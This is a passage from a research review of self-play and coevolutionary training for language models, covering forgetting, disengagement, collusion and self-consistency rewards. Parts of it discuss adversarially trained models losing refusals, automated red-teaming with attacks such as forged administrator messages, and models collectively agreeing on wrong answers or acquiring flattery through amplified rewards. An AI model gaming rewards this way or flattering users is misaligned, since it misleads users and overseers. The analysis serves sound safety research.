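Czarnecki and colleagues compare the structure of real games to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much cycling occurs. Cycles are most common among middling players, and a varied enough population should be able to improve past them. The Go results fit this account poorly because KataGo, a strong player, is part of a cycle. It beats human amateurs, who beat the adversary that beats KataGo. The account may still describe most play among strong players who haven't searched for such a cycle.

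### Programs written by language models

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested archives in the programming game Core War, where programs win by crashing their opponents. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and revised the programs, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the ones that did well.

The researchers first evolved programs against fixed opponents, with one run against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones. On average, a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of them, so each was closely fitted to its own training opponent.

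They then ran 96 lineages for many rounds. In each round, a new program evolved to beat either the latest champion alone or up to ten past champions, depending on the version of the experiment. They tested the champions in one-on-one battles against 317 human-written programs. The average share that a champion could beat or tie rose over the rounds, and one of the best champions beat 80% of them outright. Using ten past opponents instead of one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors triples among the champions by 77%.

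This agrees well with the robot experiments, and the human programs are an outside test, so the gain is more than historical progress. But robustness also rose in the lineages that trained against only the latest champion, possibly because every round began its search from all the earlier champions, whichever ones it used as opponents. Rosin and Belew had pointed out that a search can save old players either as opponents or as material for new players, and these lineages still saved them as material.

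The language model's weights stayed fixed while the programs evolved, so the experiment supports using archives but can't show whether a model forgets during training.

### Question generators that repeat themselves

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studies models that do train. It starts from R-Zero, whose proposer gets the most reward when half of the solver's answers to a mathematics question agree. The proposer loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch, but not for questions that resemble those from earlier iterations.

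The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar earlier ones. In R-Zero, the share of questions judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the run. The 4-billion-parameter solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose to 49.1 by the third iteration, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6.

R-Diverse adds a memory of past questions and penalizes the proposer for writing similar ones. It compares questions by translating each into a short program, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits matches the same puzzle about cars and wheels. It also mixes old questions into the solver's training, at a target share of 30%. Repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and the benchmark average was still rising at the fifth iteration, when it reached 52.6. Removing the memory mechanism lowered the final score by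 3 points, and removing only the old questions from the solver's training lowered it by 1.4 points.

The replayed questions resemble a hall of fame more than the penalty does, because they keep testing the solver on what it has already learned. The penalty pushes the proposer away from what it proposed before, whereas a hall of fame would require it to keep beating past opponents.

Li and colleagues describe R-Zero's problem as "mode cycling", but their figures also fit other explanations. The store of earlier questions grows with each iteration, so even a proposer that drew its questions at random would match more of them over time. A proposer that stays on a few topics also repeats itself just as much as one that leaves topics and returns to them. R-Zero's proposer persistently produced outputs with little variety, which fits staying on a few topics better than cycling. Establishing cycling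 would require showing that a type of question disappeared and then returned, as Nolfi and Floreano did for fast-moving prey.

The fall in benchmark scores doesn't show cycling either, because a self-trained model can lose what it has learned without any cycle among players. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a model on a fixed set of programming tasks with no opponent and no proposer. In one run its success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Success rates also rose and then collapsed in shorter training campaigns with several random seeds. Penalties meant to keep the model's weights or outputs close to where they had been didn't prevent the collapse. A developer therefore can't tell from a falling score alone whether cycling is the cause.

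### Losing safe behavior that no opponent tests

Forgetting matters most for designer intent when the forgotten behavior keeps a system safe. Suppose a model in adversarial training learns early on to refuse harmful requests disguised as fiction. The attacker stops succeeding with these requests and switches to another method, such as forging messages from an administrator. The training data then no longer contain requests disguised as fiction. Updates that help the model resist the forged messages might weaken its earlier refusal, and the reward wouldn't reflect the loss.

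If the attacker later goes back to fiction, the model relearns the refusal. This cycling wastes effort, but the model recovers. The refusal stays lost if the attacker never goes back, or if training stops first. Cycling alone is not goal drift, which is by definition a lasting change, but releasing a model freezes it at whatever point in the cycle it has reached. Users will then try every kind of attack, including those the last training opponent had given up.

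Even so, a model that stops refusing one particular request looks more like it has lost a skill than changed its aims. Losing something broader, such as a general tendency to put its developer's rules above a stranger's instructions, would be goal drift.

An archive of old attacks would guard against the first kind of loss, but it can't protect behavior that no attacker ever targeted, such as asking before deleting a user's files. To protect that behavior, developers need tests that stay in training whatever the opponents do. These tests would serve the same purpose as the obstacles in Nolfi and Floreano's five arenas.

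None of these experiments shows directly that a model learned a safe behavior and then lost it because opponents stopped testing it. *Digital Red Queen* and *R-Diverse* did not measure safety. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) comes closer. When only the defender trained, against attacks that did not adapt, it quickly became almost perfectly harmless on those attacks but did poorly on unfamiliar benchmarks. A defender that trained alongside a changing attacker was substantially more robust. This shows that defenders fit the attacks they train against, but not that they forget, because the first defender may never have learned the defenses it lacked.

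A direct test for forgetting would replay early attacks against later checkpoints of the defender. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), a report on OpenAI's automated red-teaming, describes a similar test of the attacker. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking each saved version of the defender, so the attacker had apparently not forgotten how to beat old opponents. When trained against only one defender, however, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The defenders' average robustness to held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily during self-play, which is evidence against wholesale forgetting, although an average can keep rising while one particular refusal disappears.

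## When one side wins every contest and learning stops

Players can lose skills that no opponent tests, but they can also lose skills that every opponent tests if one side wins every contest. This second failure is called disengagement. All players on the same side get the same score, so an evolutionary algorithm picks parents on both sides at random.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, studied disengagement with the simplest numbers game, in which a player is a string of 100 bits and the player with more ones wins. They evolved 25 "hosts" against 25 "parasites" and biased mutation in the parasites' favor. A mutated host bit was equally likely to become a one or a zero, but a mutated parasite bit became a one 75% of the time. In a typical run, the parasites pulled so far ahead that the populations disengaged from about generation 250 to generation 500. During this time,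 the hosts fell to about 50 ones and the parasites to about 75, which is what mutation alone would produce.

Without selection, chance determines which players reproduce, and mutation bias moves the population's average toward its mutation level. The fall is quick. Each bit had a 3% chance of mutating per generation, so the distance between the average and that level shrinks by 3% each generation. Hosts that average 90 ones would be down to 70 after 23 generations and 60 after 46.

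The contest resumed only when a lucky set of mutations closed the gap. When Cartlidge set the parasite bias to 90%, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and stayed disengaged for the rest of the run.

Such advantages are common in practice. Evading is easier at first than pursuing, and finding a list that defeats a poor sorting network is easier than finding a good network. A red-teaming attacker that can no longer break the defender is in the same position as the hosts. Sometimes only one side loses its signal. In Cartlidge's poker example, players who give away information lose money, so they learn to hide it. Skill at reading opponents then earns nothing, and selection no longer maintains it.

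### Eight attempts at one task

GRPO loses its signal in the same way when a model's eight attempts at a task are all right or all wrong. If four are right and four are wrong, the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of eight gives no signal is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

This is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.9 and 92% when p is 0.99. A model that improves from 90% to 99% on a fixed set of tasks therefore goes from learning on 57% of them to learning on 8%.

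In evolution, mutation keeps changing the bit strings after selection stops. But when disengagement in GRPO makes the advantage zero, the model's weights stay the same unless something else in the training changes them.

### Rewarding parasites for losing sometimes

Cartlidge and Bullock took their remedy from disease. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Later strains were milder, because a virus that kills its host too quickly has little time to spread. Parasites in evolutionary algorithms had no such restraint, since they scored best by beating every host. Cartlidge and Bullock instead gave each parasite a fitness of

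f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ².

Here x is the parasite's score divided by the score of the best parasite in its generation, and λ, the virulence, is a number between 0.5 and 1. Fitness is highest when x equals λ. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters as often as the best one has a fitness of 2 − 1 = 1. The best parasite has a fitness of 2.67 − 1.78 = 0.89, the same as a parasite that wins half as often. With λ = 1, more wins always mean higher fitness, as in an ordinary algorithm.

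When they repeated the run described above but switched to λ = 0.75 at generation 250, the long disengagement did not occur. With λ = 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout. Cartlidge's thesis averaged 50 runs for each of many settings and found the same pattern, and the benefit was largest where the parasites' advantage was largest.

Restrained parasites are weaker opponents, so players improve less against them. Cartlidge measured this effect in a single population that played against itself and so had no separate opponent to fall behind. After 600 generations, the players averaged 99.1% ones with λ = 1, 94.8% with λ = 0.75 and 75.1% with λ = 0.5.

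Reducing virulence also has to begin before the populations disengage. Once every parasite wins every contest, they all have x = 1 and therefore the same fitness, whatever λ is. In 30 runs that began disengaged, reducing virulence made no difference to how long the populations took to re-engage.

Nobody knows the best λ in advance, and it can change during a run. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) presents a method that adjusts it continuously, lowering virulence when the population's average score rises above a target. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) proposes a simpler method with nothing to tune. When the gap between the two sides grows, it replaces some of the leading side's best players with copies of its worst, and does the reverse for the trailing side. But under its formula, the method has no effect once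 disengagement is complete.

### Varied players and varied scores

Keeping the players varied might seem a more direct solution. A popular method is resource sharing, in which each opponent is worth one point, split among everyone who beats it, so a player earns more for beating an opponent that few others can beat.

Cartlidge and Bullock compared the two remedies in a matching game between populations of 50 bit strings. A parasite made up mostly of ones usually tests whether the host has ones in the same places, and a parasite made up mostly of zeros usually tests for zeros. The host wins if it matches in at least 30 places. Hosts full of ones do well on the first test and badly on the second. A balanced host can do reasonably well on both, but is harder to evolve. Typical runs went as follows:

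| Virulence | Resource sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | No | Hosts cycle between mostly ones and mostly zeros, with some disengagement |
| λ = 1 | Yes | Hosts split into two groups of specialists and stay split |
| λ = 0.5 | No | Hosts become generalists |
| λ = 0.5 | Yes | Hosts split at first, then become generalists |

With resource sharing alone, the hosts as a group won about half their contests, but each specialist was helpless against half the tests. Greater variety among the hosts had helped produce this mediocre stable state. Variety doesn't guarantee engagement, since a population can contain many kinds of player that all lose to every opponent. Selection needs differences in scores, which reduced virulence encourages directly. The paper shows a typical run for each condition and doesn't report how often the outcomes varied.

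### Paying proposers for middling difficulty

Language-model self-play uses much the same remedy. If p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one, the reward for R-Zero's proposer can be written as

1 − 2|p − ½|,

before deductions for repetition. With λ = 0.5, the virulence formula simplifies to 4x(1 − x). Both expressions are zero at 0 and 1 and reach their maximum of 1 at one half. When right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, p(1 − p) is also the square of the standard deviation in GRPO's formula. So the proposer is in effect earning rewards for keeping the solver's scores varied, without which the solver can't learn.

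R-Zero discards questions on which fewer than 30% or more than 70% of the solver's answers agree. This should prevent either the proposer or the solver from winning every time, but runs still plateau.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* follows R-Zero for five iterations with two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Almost all the narrowing in the proposer's questions happened between the first and second iterations. The solver's average agreement rose from 50% to 86% for the 4B model and from 71% to 92% for the 8B model, so most questions had become too easy. By the last iteration, only 6.4% of the 8B model's questions fell in the required range. Measures of repeated wording barely changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem.

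The paper's remedy is to block a random selection of tokens in each batch, which prevents the proposer from settling on fixed phrasings. With a quarter of the tokens blocked, 17.6% of the larger model's questions fell in the range. The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| R-Zero, 15% of tokens blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
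| R-Zero, 25% of tokens blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

R-Zero alone barely improved the larger model, but blocking tokens helped it considerably. The smaller model's best result was only one point above plain R-Zero, which could easily be noise. The researchers also trained a new 4B model on questions from the larger model's runs, after an outside model had checked the answers. It averaged 41.3 on seven benchmarks with the more varied questions and 38.2 with R-Zero's, so the more varied questions were themselves better.

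Too much randomness causes a different failure. When the researchers raised the proposer's sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes its outputs more random, it couldn't produce enough valid questions to finish the first iteration. (A filter that accepts only valid proposals can exhaust the supply too.)

Reinforcement learning may cause this narrowing even without coevolution. A model trained on a fixed set of school mathematics problems, with no proposer, also lost most of the randomness in its outputs within 100 steps. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's outputs on whatever already earns rewards, and this applies to a proposer too.

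### Difficult questions that teach nothing new

A question can be at the right level of difficulty without teaching anything. A solver might get half of a set of long multiplications right because it sometimes drops a digit. A thousand more of these problems would keep its scores varied but wouldn't teach it a new method.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play should instead increase the learnable information in its training data. Their definition starts from the shortest way to describe some data X using a model P that the learner has the capacity to run:

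minimize |P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the information needed to fill in what the model fails to predict. Learnable information is the value of the first term when the sum of the two is as small as possible. A thousand copies of the same arithmetic problem contain very little learnable information because a tiny model predicts them all. A thousand random digits also contain very little, because no model predicts them better than chance. Data with a complicated pattern that the learner can discover contain more.

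In practice, researchers estimate this by training a model on the data and adding up how much easier each token becomes to predict. A token that takes 3 bits to encode when it first appears in training and 1 bit afterward adds 2 bits to the total, while a random token that takes 3 bits both times adds nothing.

Liu and colleagues measured learnable information in self-play on programming tasks, using small Qwen models. It fluctuated sharply between iterations instead of growing. They describe the experiments as small-scale and diagnostic, and note that the measure is new and that learnable information may not be useful for the task. *Vocabulary Dropout* applies the same measure to its mathematics questions and reports about 35% more learnable information when it blocks tokens.

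Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, tracked a simpler quantity over a longer run. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measured how much harder the next round's text was for this model to predict:

gain = average cost of new text − average cost of old text.

If the old text costs 2.0 per token and the new text 2.3, the gain is 0.3. The researchers ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B for 15 rounds and sampled eight solutions to each of 500 test problems. The gain reached zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked:

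| Round | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight tries | Distinct correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

In all six self-training methods tested, the gain fell below a preset threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below the threshold raised the methods' average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within one percentage point of the result from picking the best checkpoint in hindsight.

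That makes the gain a useful warning sign, but it measures novelty more than learnability. If the small model fits the old text perfectly, the gain equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds' distributions plus the change in entropy from the old round to the new one. A proposer that switched to gibberish would therefore get a high gain. The gain can also be zero for new text if entropy has fallen by as much as the divergence.

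The decline in this run also isn't strictly disengagement, because the solver was still training on questions of middling difficulty, where its answers differed and most groups of answers gave a signal. The solver may have stopped learning anything new from that signal, or the signal may have been wrong. R-Zero has no answer key, and *Vocabulary Dropout* reports that by the last iteration of its runs only about 32–39% of the proposer's answers were correct.

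Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, also argue that difficulty is too crude a guide, since many different questions can expose the same mistake. Their system compares failed attempts with ones that reached the most common answer, records the cause of each failure, and has the proposer write questions aimed at the causes that recur. With this system, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 67.8% with R-Zero. However, a separate model diagnoses the failures, so some of the improvement may come from that model rather than the self-play loop. *OCNR* instead trains a detector on past questions and rewards the proposer for writing ones unlike them, which resembles the memory that Li and colleagues added in R-Diverse.

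### What changes while the contest gives no signal

Once the contest stopped affecting the bit strings, they drifted toward whatever mutation favored. Similarly, while a self-play contest gives no signal, other pressures and chance should determine how a model changes relative to what its designer intended.

In GRPO, those pressures have to come from other parts of the training. The *Vocabulary Dropout* runs used a penalty for moving away from a reference model, along with weight decay, which pulls all the weights slightly toward zero. The penalty should hold a model's behavior in place, but only if the reference stays the same. Wang and colleagues reset the reference at the start of every round, so small changes could still add up over 15 rounds.

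Small extra rewards could matter much more when every answer is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a judge adds 0.01 if the answer flatters the user, and four of the eight answers are flattering. If half of the flattering answers and half of the others are right, flattery raises an answer's advantage by only 0.02. But if all eight are right, the rewards are 1.01 and 1.00, and the standard deviation is just 0.005. The flattering answers then get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, a difference of 2. The same bonus has a hundred times more influence because the answers no longer differ in task reward. GRPO would amplify random noise in the rewards just as much.

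This follows from the formula, but none of these studies tested for it. They measured stalled or declining skill, narrower questions and fewer ways of solving a problem, all in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, but not honesty, refusals or anything else that would show a change in aims. A model that has only one way left to solve an equation hasn't acquired a new goal. Disengagement might protect a model's aims, since a run with no signal and no other pressures would leave the weights unchanged.

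Developers could test the prediction with data they already have. GRPO computes rewards for every group of answers, so developers can record how often the main task gives no signal because it rewards every answer in a group equally. They could then test saved checkpoints for traits such as flattery and see whether these change faster when the task no longer distinguishes between answers.

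## Collusion and rewards produced by the players themselves

Players can also stop improving while both keep scoring well. Suppose two chess programs train against each other and both learn an opening that leads to a quick draw. Each earns half a point per game, as much as it would average by playing hard against an equal opponent, so training gives neither an incentive to learn the rest of the game.

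This is a mediocre stable state, which Cartlidge compares to a local optimum in ordinary search. Researchers also call such arrangements collusion, although the players don't have to communicate or intend anything.

### A game with friends and enemies

In *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning*, Ficici and Pollack (1998) observed that self-play often ends in mediocre stable states and designed a game to study why. One population of programs generates strings of zeros and ones, and two other populations, one "friendly" and one "hostile", try to predict them. A generator does well when the friendly predictors guess its output and the hostile ones don't. Because the players output strings of bits, researchers can use information theory to measure how complex their behavior has become, separately from their scores.

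The payoffs show how a stall could arise. A generator that prints only zeros is easy for both kinds of predictor, and one whose output looks random is hard for both. To score well, a generator needs a pattern that friendly predictors can follow and hostile ones can't, and the pattern has to become more elaborate as the hostile predictors improve.

Without the friendly predictors, the generators could print zeros until the hostile predictors had learned to guess zero, then switch to ones, then switch back. Both sides would win about half the time in the long run, and neither would have to handle anything more complicated than a constant string.

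*Coevolutionary Statics*, a set of workshop slides, traces both collusion and mediocre stable states to a lack of objective information about a player, meaning information that doesn't depend on the other players. Hillis's 65,536 test sequences provided such information.

### How competitors come to share a habit

Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, explain collusion as a feedback loop. If the positions in a game are divided into two regions, X and Y, a player that specializes in X gains by steering games into X. As more games go there, specializing in X becomes more advantageous.

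An opponent can break this loop. If player A always steers into X, player B gets good at X, and A no longer gains by going there. But if both players influence where the game goes, a larger loop can form. A's preference for X leads B to specialize in X. B then steers games into X as well, which rewards A for specializing further.

For example, suppose both players have skill 80 in X and 40 in Y, and both steer into X. A mutation produces a player with 78 in X and 70 in Y. This player is much better overall, but it still steers into X, where it is slightly weaker, so selection discards it. Another mutant steers into Y but still has skill 40 there, so it has no advantage over an opponent with the same skill. Escaping from X therefore requires both changes at once.

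According to Blair and Pollack, players can also settle into repeated draws or take turns opening with bad moves that give the other an easy win.

Blair and Pollack developed this account to explain why self-play had succeeded in backgammon. In 1992, Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network to play the game against itself, and it eventually surpassed a network trained on a human expert's moves. Many people credited his learning algorithm, but Blair and Pollack got good results with a much cruder method. They randomly altered a network, played a few games between the old and new versions, and moved the old one 5% of the way toward the new one if the new one won clearly. After 100,000 generations, their program won 40% of its games against a strong public program.

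Blair and Pollack concluded that backgammon itself discourages collusion. The game has no draws, and the dice take players into positions that neither would have chosen. Because of the dice, a player that is handed an easy win might still lose. In their program's games, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the players could still hit each other's pieces. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the dice. Randomly blocking tokens, which helped R-Zero's proposer, may have worked similarly, by forcing it away from its usual phrasings.

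### When agreement counts as being right

Backgammon players could at most collude over which positions to reach, because the rules decide who wins. Two language models that train each other without an answer key can also affect which answers count as right.

A self-consistency reward is a common substitute for an answer key. The solver answers the same question n times, and if k of the answers are the same, each of those k receives a reward of k/n. Designers hope that right answers will agree with one another while mistakes differ.

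Suppose a solver is asked 16 times what a program prints. The true output is 12, and every wrong answer is 7. The gap in the table is the average reward minus the true accuracy, and the last column gives the result of the GRPO formula.

| Answers of 7 (wrong) | Answers of 12 (right) | Average reward | Accuracy | Gap | Advantage of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.63 | −0.09 | +0.77 |
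| 10 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.16 | −1.29 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.82 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | No right answers |

Training makes right answers more common when most answers are right and rarer when most are wrong, with the heaviest penalty falling on the last remaining right answer. Sixteen identical wrong answers all earn a perfect reward, and learning stops because their rewards are equal. Switching to a reward for correctness at that point wouldn't restart learning, since all 16 answers would earn 0 until the solver produced a right answer by chance.

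If the proposer earns more when the solver fails, 16 wrong answers give both roles the maximum reward. This is a mediocre stable state in which the players determine the result as well as the style of play.

Earlier work on self-rewarded training had mixed results. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) cite a 2026 analysis by He and colleagues, which found that self-generated rewards work when a model's confidence matches its correctness and fail catastrophically when it doesn't. They also cite a 2025 study by Shafayat and colleagues as evidence of widespread instability. Most researchers have responded by trying to design better rewards, but Pu and colleagues argue that which questions get into the training data matters more.

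### Seven ways to train one model

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to play both proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role. The proposer wrote a Python program and an input, and the solver predicted what the program would print. A Python interpreter could run the program to find the true output, and the researchers varied where the training used this information.

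A gate decided whether a question entered the training data. The strict gate ran each proposed program twice and admitted it only if it finished and printed the same output both times. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format got in.

The rewards could also use the interpreter. A grounded solver earned 1 for matching the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise, while an ungrounded solver earned the self-consistency reward for a group of 16 answers. The proposer earned 1 minus the share of eight further answers that were right, meaning that they matched the interpreter's output if the proposer was grounded, or the output the proposer itself had claimed if it was ungrounded.

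The researchers repeated the experiment on a simplified version of the task, using a small language the model had not seen before. Its programs were expressions such as ADD(x, MUL(x, y)), which gives 15 when x is 3 and y is 4. The language had 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and each expression always gave the same single whole number for the same inputs.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on twin task |
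|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

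On Python, every run that used the gate succeeded in learning, while every run without it failed almost completely. The researchers found the same difference when they tested the models on predicting a program's input and on writing code.

Perhaps the most surprising result is in the third row, where the solver was never told whether an answer was correct, yet did nearly as well as the fully grounded one. The gate removed questions that had no definite answer, but didn't give the solver any answers. On the remaining questions, the most common answer must have been right often enough for agreement to be a useful guide.

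Without the gate, the self-consistency runs ended close to the last row of the earlier table. The gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps, so nearly all the answers agreed and nearly all were wrong. Bad questions earned the highest rewards because they were the easiest to agree on, and this gave them a large influence on training.

### Why honest rewards failed too

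Two of the failed Python runs had a grounded solver, which couldn't earn reward by agreeing on a wrong answer. Pu and colleagues attribute these failures to the questions. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on such things as the arbitrary order in which Python lists the members of a set. If a program prints "a, b" on one run and "b, a" on the next, the recorded answer depends partly on chance, and so does the reward for matching it.

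The twin task supports this explanation, since its expressions can't be ambiguous. On this task, the two ungated runs with a grounded solver stayed close to where they started, while both ungated self-consistency runs got worse. So agreement on wrong answers can make a solver worse even when every question has one clear answer, but the grounded solvers' failure seems to depend on Python.

If rewards depended mostly on luck, I would expect the solvers' accuracy to stay roughly the same, but it fell from 14% to below 1%. Ambiguous programs may explain why the solvers didn't learn, but something else probably caused the drop.

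The twin-task results are also noisier than the Python ones. Each score comes from 150 problems, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points. The two large declines far exceed this, but the gains of 7 to 10 points with the gate on are only around two standard errors.

### The grounded proposer that made things worse

When Pu and colleagues paired a grounded proposer, which has access to the truth, with a self-consistency solver and no gate, the Python run collapsed sooner than the one with an ungrounded proposer, which marks its own questions. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer writing cleaner programs, on which a solver can reach agreement faster, whether or not the answer is right.

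The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one pair of runs on one model, and the researchers report no repeats with different random seeds. On the twin task, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 38%, compared with 18% for the run with the ungrounded one. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous questions. The result does show that a grounded proposer can't be relied on to rescue a solver rewarded for agreeing with itself.

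### Leaks in the gate

Real gates make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested a leaky one. It admitted every valid program and let each invalid one through with a fixed probability. Even at a fixed leak rate, such as 5%, the share of invalid programs in the training data depends on how many the proposer writes. Both roles used ungrounded rewards.

With no leak, the gap between reward and accuracy in training was 0.16. At a 5% leak, the gap rose to 0.44, but accuracy on new questions of the same kind barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy was still 65.1% at a 20% leak but only 0.4% at 40%. It therefore collapsed somewhere between 20% and 40%, well above the 5% leak at which the training gap had already widened.

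The researchers also tracked an average that included easier questions and other kinds of task. At a 40% leak, this average was 32.9%, slightly above its pre-training level of 31.6%, even though the solver had almost entirely lost the skill it was training on. The average fell below its pre-training level only at a 70% leak, where it was 30.5%.

That last threshold depends on the choice of baseline. A drop of one point in a single run could easily be noise. Training with a strict gate raised the average to 61.9%, but at a 40% leak nearly all of that gain was already gone. A developer who checked only that the model was no worse than before training would have missed this.

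Even a small leak may not be safe. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let it leak at 5%. The model's accuracy stayed close to that of the strictly gated run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the strict run. Oddly, this is much worse than the run that leaked at 5% from the start. Only repeated runs could show whether a late leak does more harm or results vary widely from run to run.

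Static tasks seem to tolerate more error. According to Pu and colleagues, Plesner and colleagues found in 2026 that a checker with up to 15% wrong labels recovered most of the performance of a perfect one. Theoretical work by Rad and colleagues puts the point at which learning reverses at

true positive rate − false positive rate = 0.

The leaky gate admits all valid programs, so its true positive rate is 1, and at a 40% leak the difference between its true and false positive rates is still 0.6. Pu and colleagues infer that self-play amplifies errors, because bad questions change the proposer, which then writes more of them. They may well be right, but the comparison with earlier studies is loose because those studies concern errors in marking answers, whereas this gate makes errors in admitting questions. The solver in these runs also had no reliable marks to begin with.

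A strict gate doesn't keep the model learning, either. In the fully grounded run, the model improved quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly as it reused old questions, and stopped improving after about step 440. In the strictly gated run of the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of the proposer's late questions entered the training data. Most of the others were the wrong difficulty, so loosening the gate wouldn't have helped.

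### A guide that scores the questions

Valid questions can still be useless. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in mathematics, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proposer wrote each problem as a formal statement, so the checker could judge proofs of it and provide a grounded reward. This training therefore already had much of what the gate supplied for Python.

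The aim was to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed problems. For each one that the solver hadn't yet solved, the proposer wrote a simpler related problem. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored how relevant and how clearly stated the new problem was. The proposer's reward was

(1 − s) × g,

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded and g is the guide's score. The first factor dropped to zero for problems that the solver never solved and for the easiest 30%. A problem solved in two of eight attempts, with a guide score of 0.5, would earn 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 before rescaling.

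Without the guide, the proposer's problems degenerated over a long run. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length, and more than 80% of them required proving that at least one of several statements was true, compared with under 10% of the original problems. The proposer's problems were at the right level of difficulty, and the solver had more of them to train on than with the guide, but it solved fewer of the original problems.

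The effect on the solver was small, however. Bailey and colleagues estimated that, given unlimited training, the solver would solve 67.1% of the original problems with the guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences of less than 1.1 percentage points.

Connecting the proposer to the unsolved problems mattered more. When the researchers removed both this connection and the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems. An untrained proposer did better than that, but worse than the trained proposer that lacked only the guide. So a proposer that exploited its reward still helped, as long as it had to base each problem on a real one.

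With the guide, the 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. But the smaller model had made 6.3 million attempts in training, while the larger one had four attempts at each problem.

The guide also brought in outside judgment. Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems during a long test run, revised the guide's instructions whenever they found a new flaw, and then kept the guide fixed. They expect that the guide would have to learn during training to help with the hardest problems, because which kinds of problem are useful would change. But a guide that learned from the two players' results would become a third player, and its scores could drift along with theirs.

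### Gate or reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on the data rather than the reward. Their seven Python runs clearly support this, but their gate works by running programs, so even the runs they call ungrounded relied on outside information. On the twin task, a grounded solver remained stable without a gate because the language itself ruled out ambiguous questions. In each case, the solver was protected because the questions had definite answers and something favored the right ones.

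The gate also doesn't change the payoffs, so sixteen identical wrong answers to a valid question still earn a perfect self-consistency reward. The gate makes this less likely, because the solver more often starts with a majority of right answers, but a grounded reward removes the incentive to agree on a wrong answer. A developer who has an interpreter or a proof checker should therefore use it for both the gate and the reward.

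The Lean experiments show why the proposer's reward still matters when there is a gate, which can reject a question that has no answer but not one that has an answer and teaches nothing. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward usefulness more directly by favoring tasks that would push the solver's weights in the same direction as a set of reference tasks. In Lean, the references were proofs that the solver had found and the checker had verified. The proposer could see some of these proofs and learned to copy them, since a copy pushes the weights in the same direction as the original. An extra reward for novelty reduced the copying. With it, the method solved as many problems as a difficulty-based reward did in 150 rounds, using 40% less computing time.

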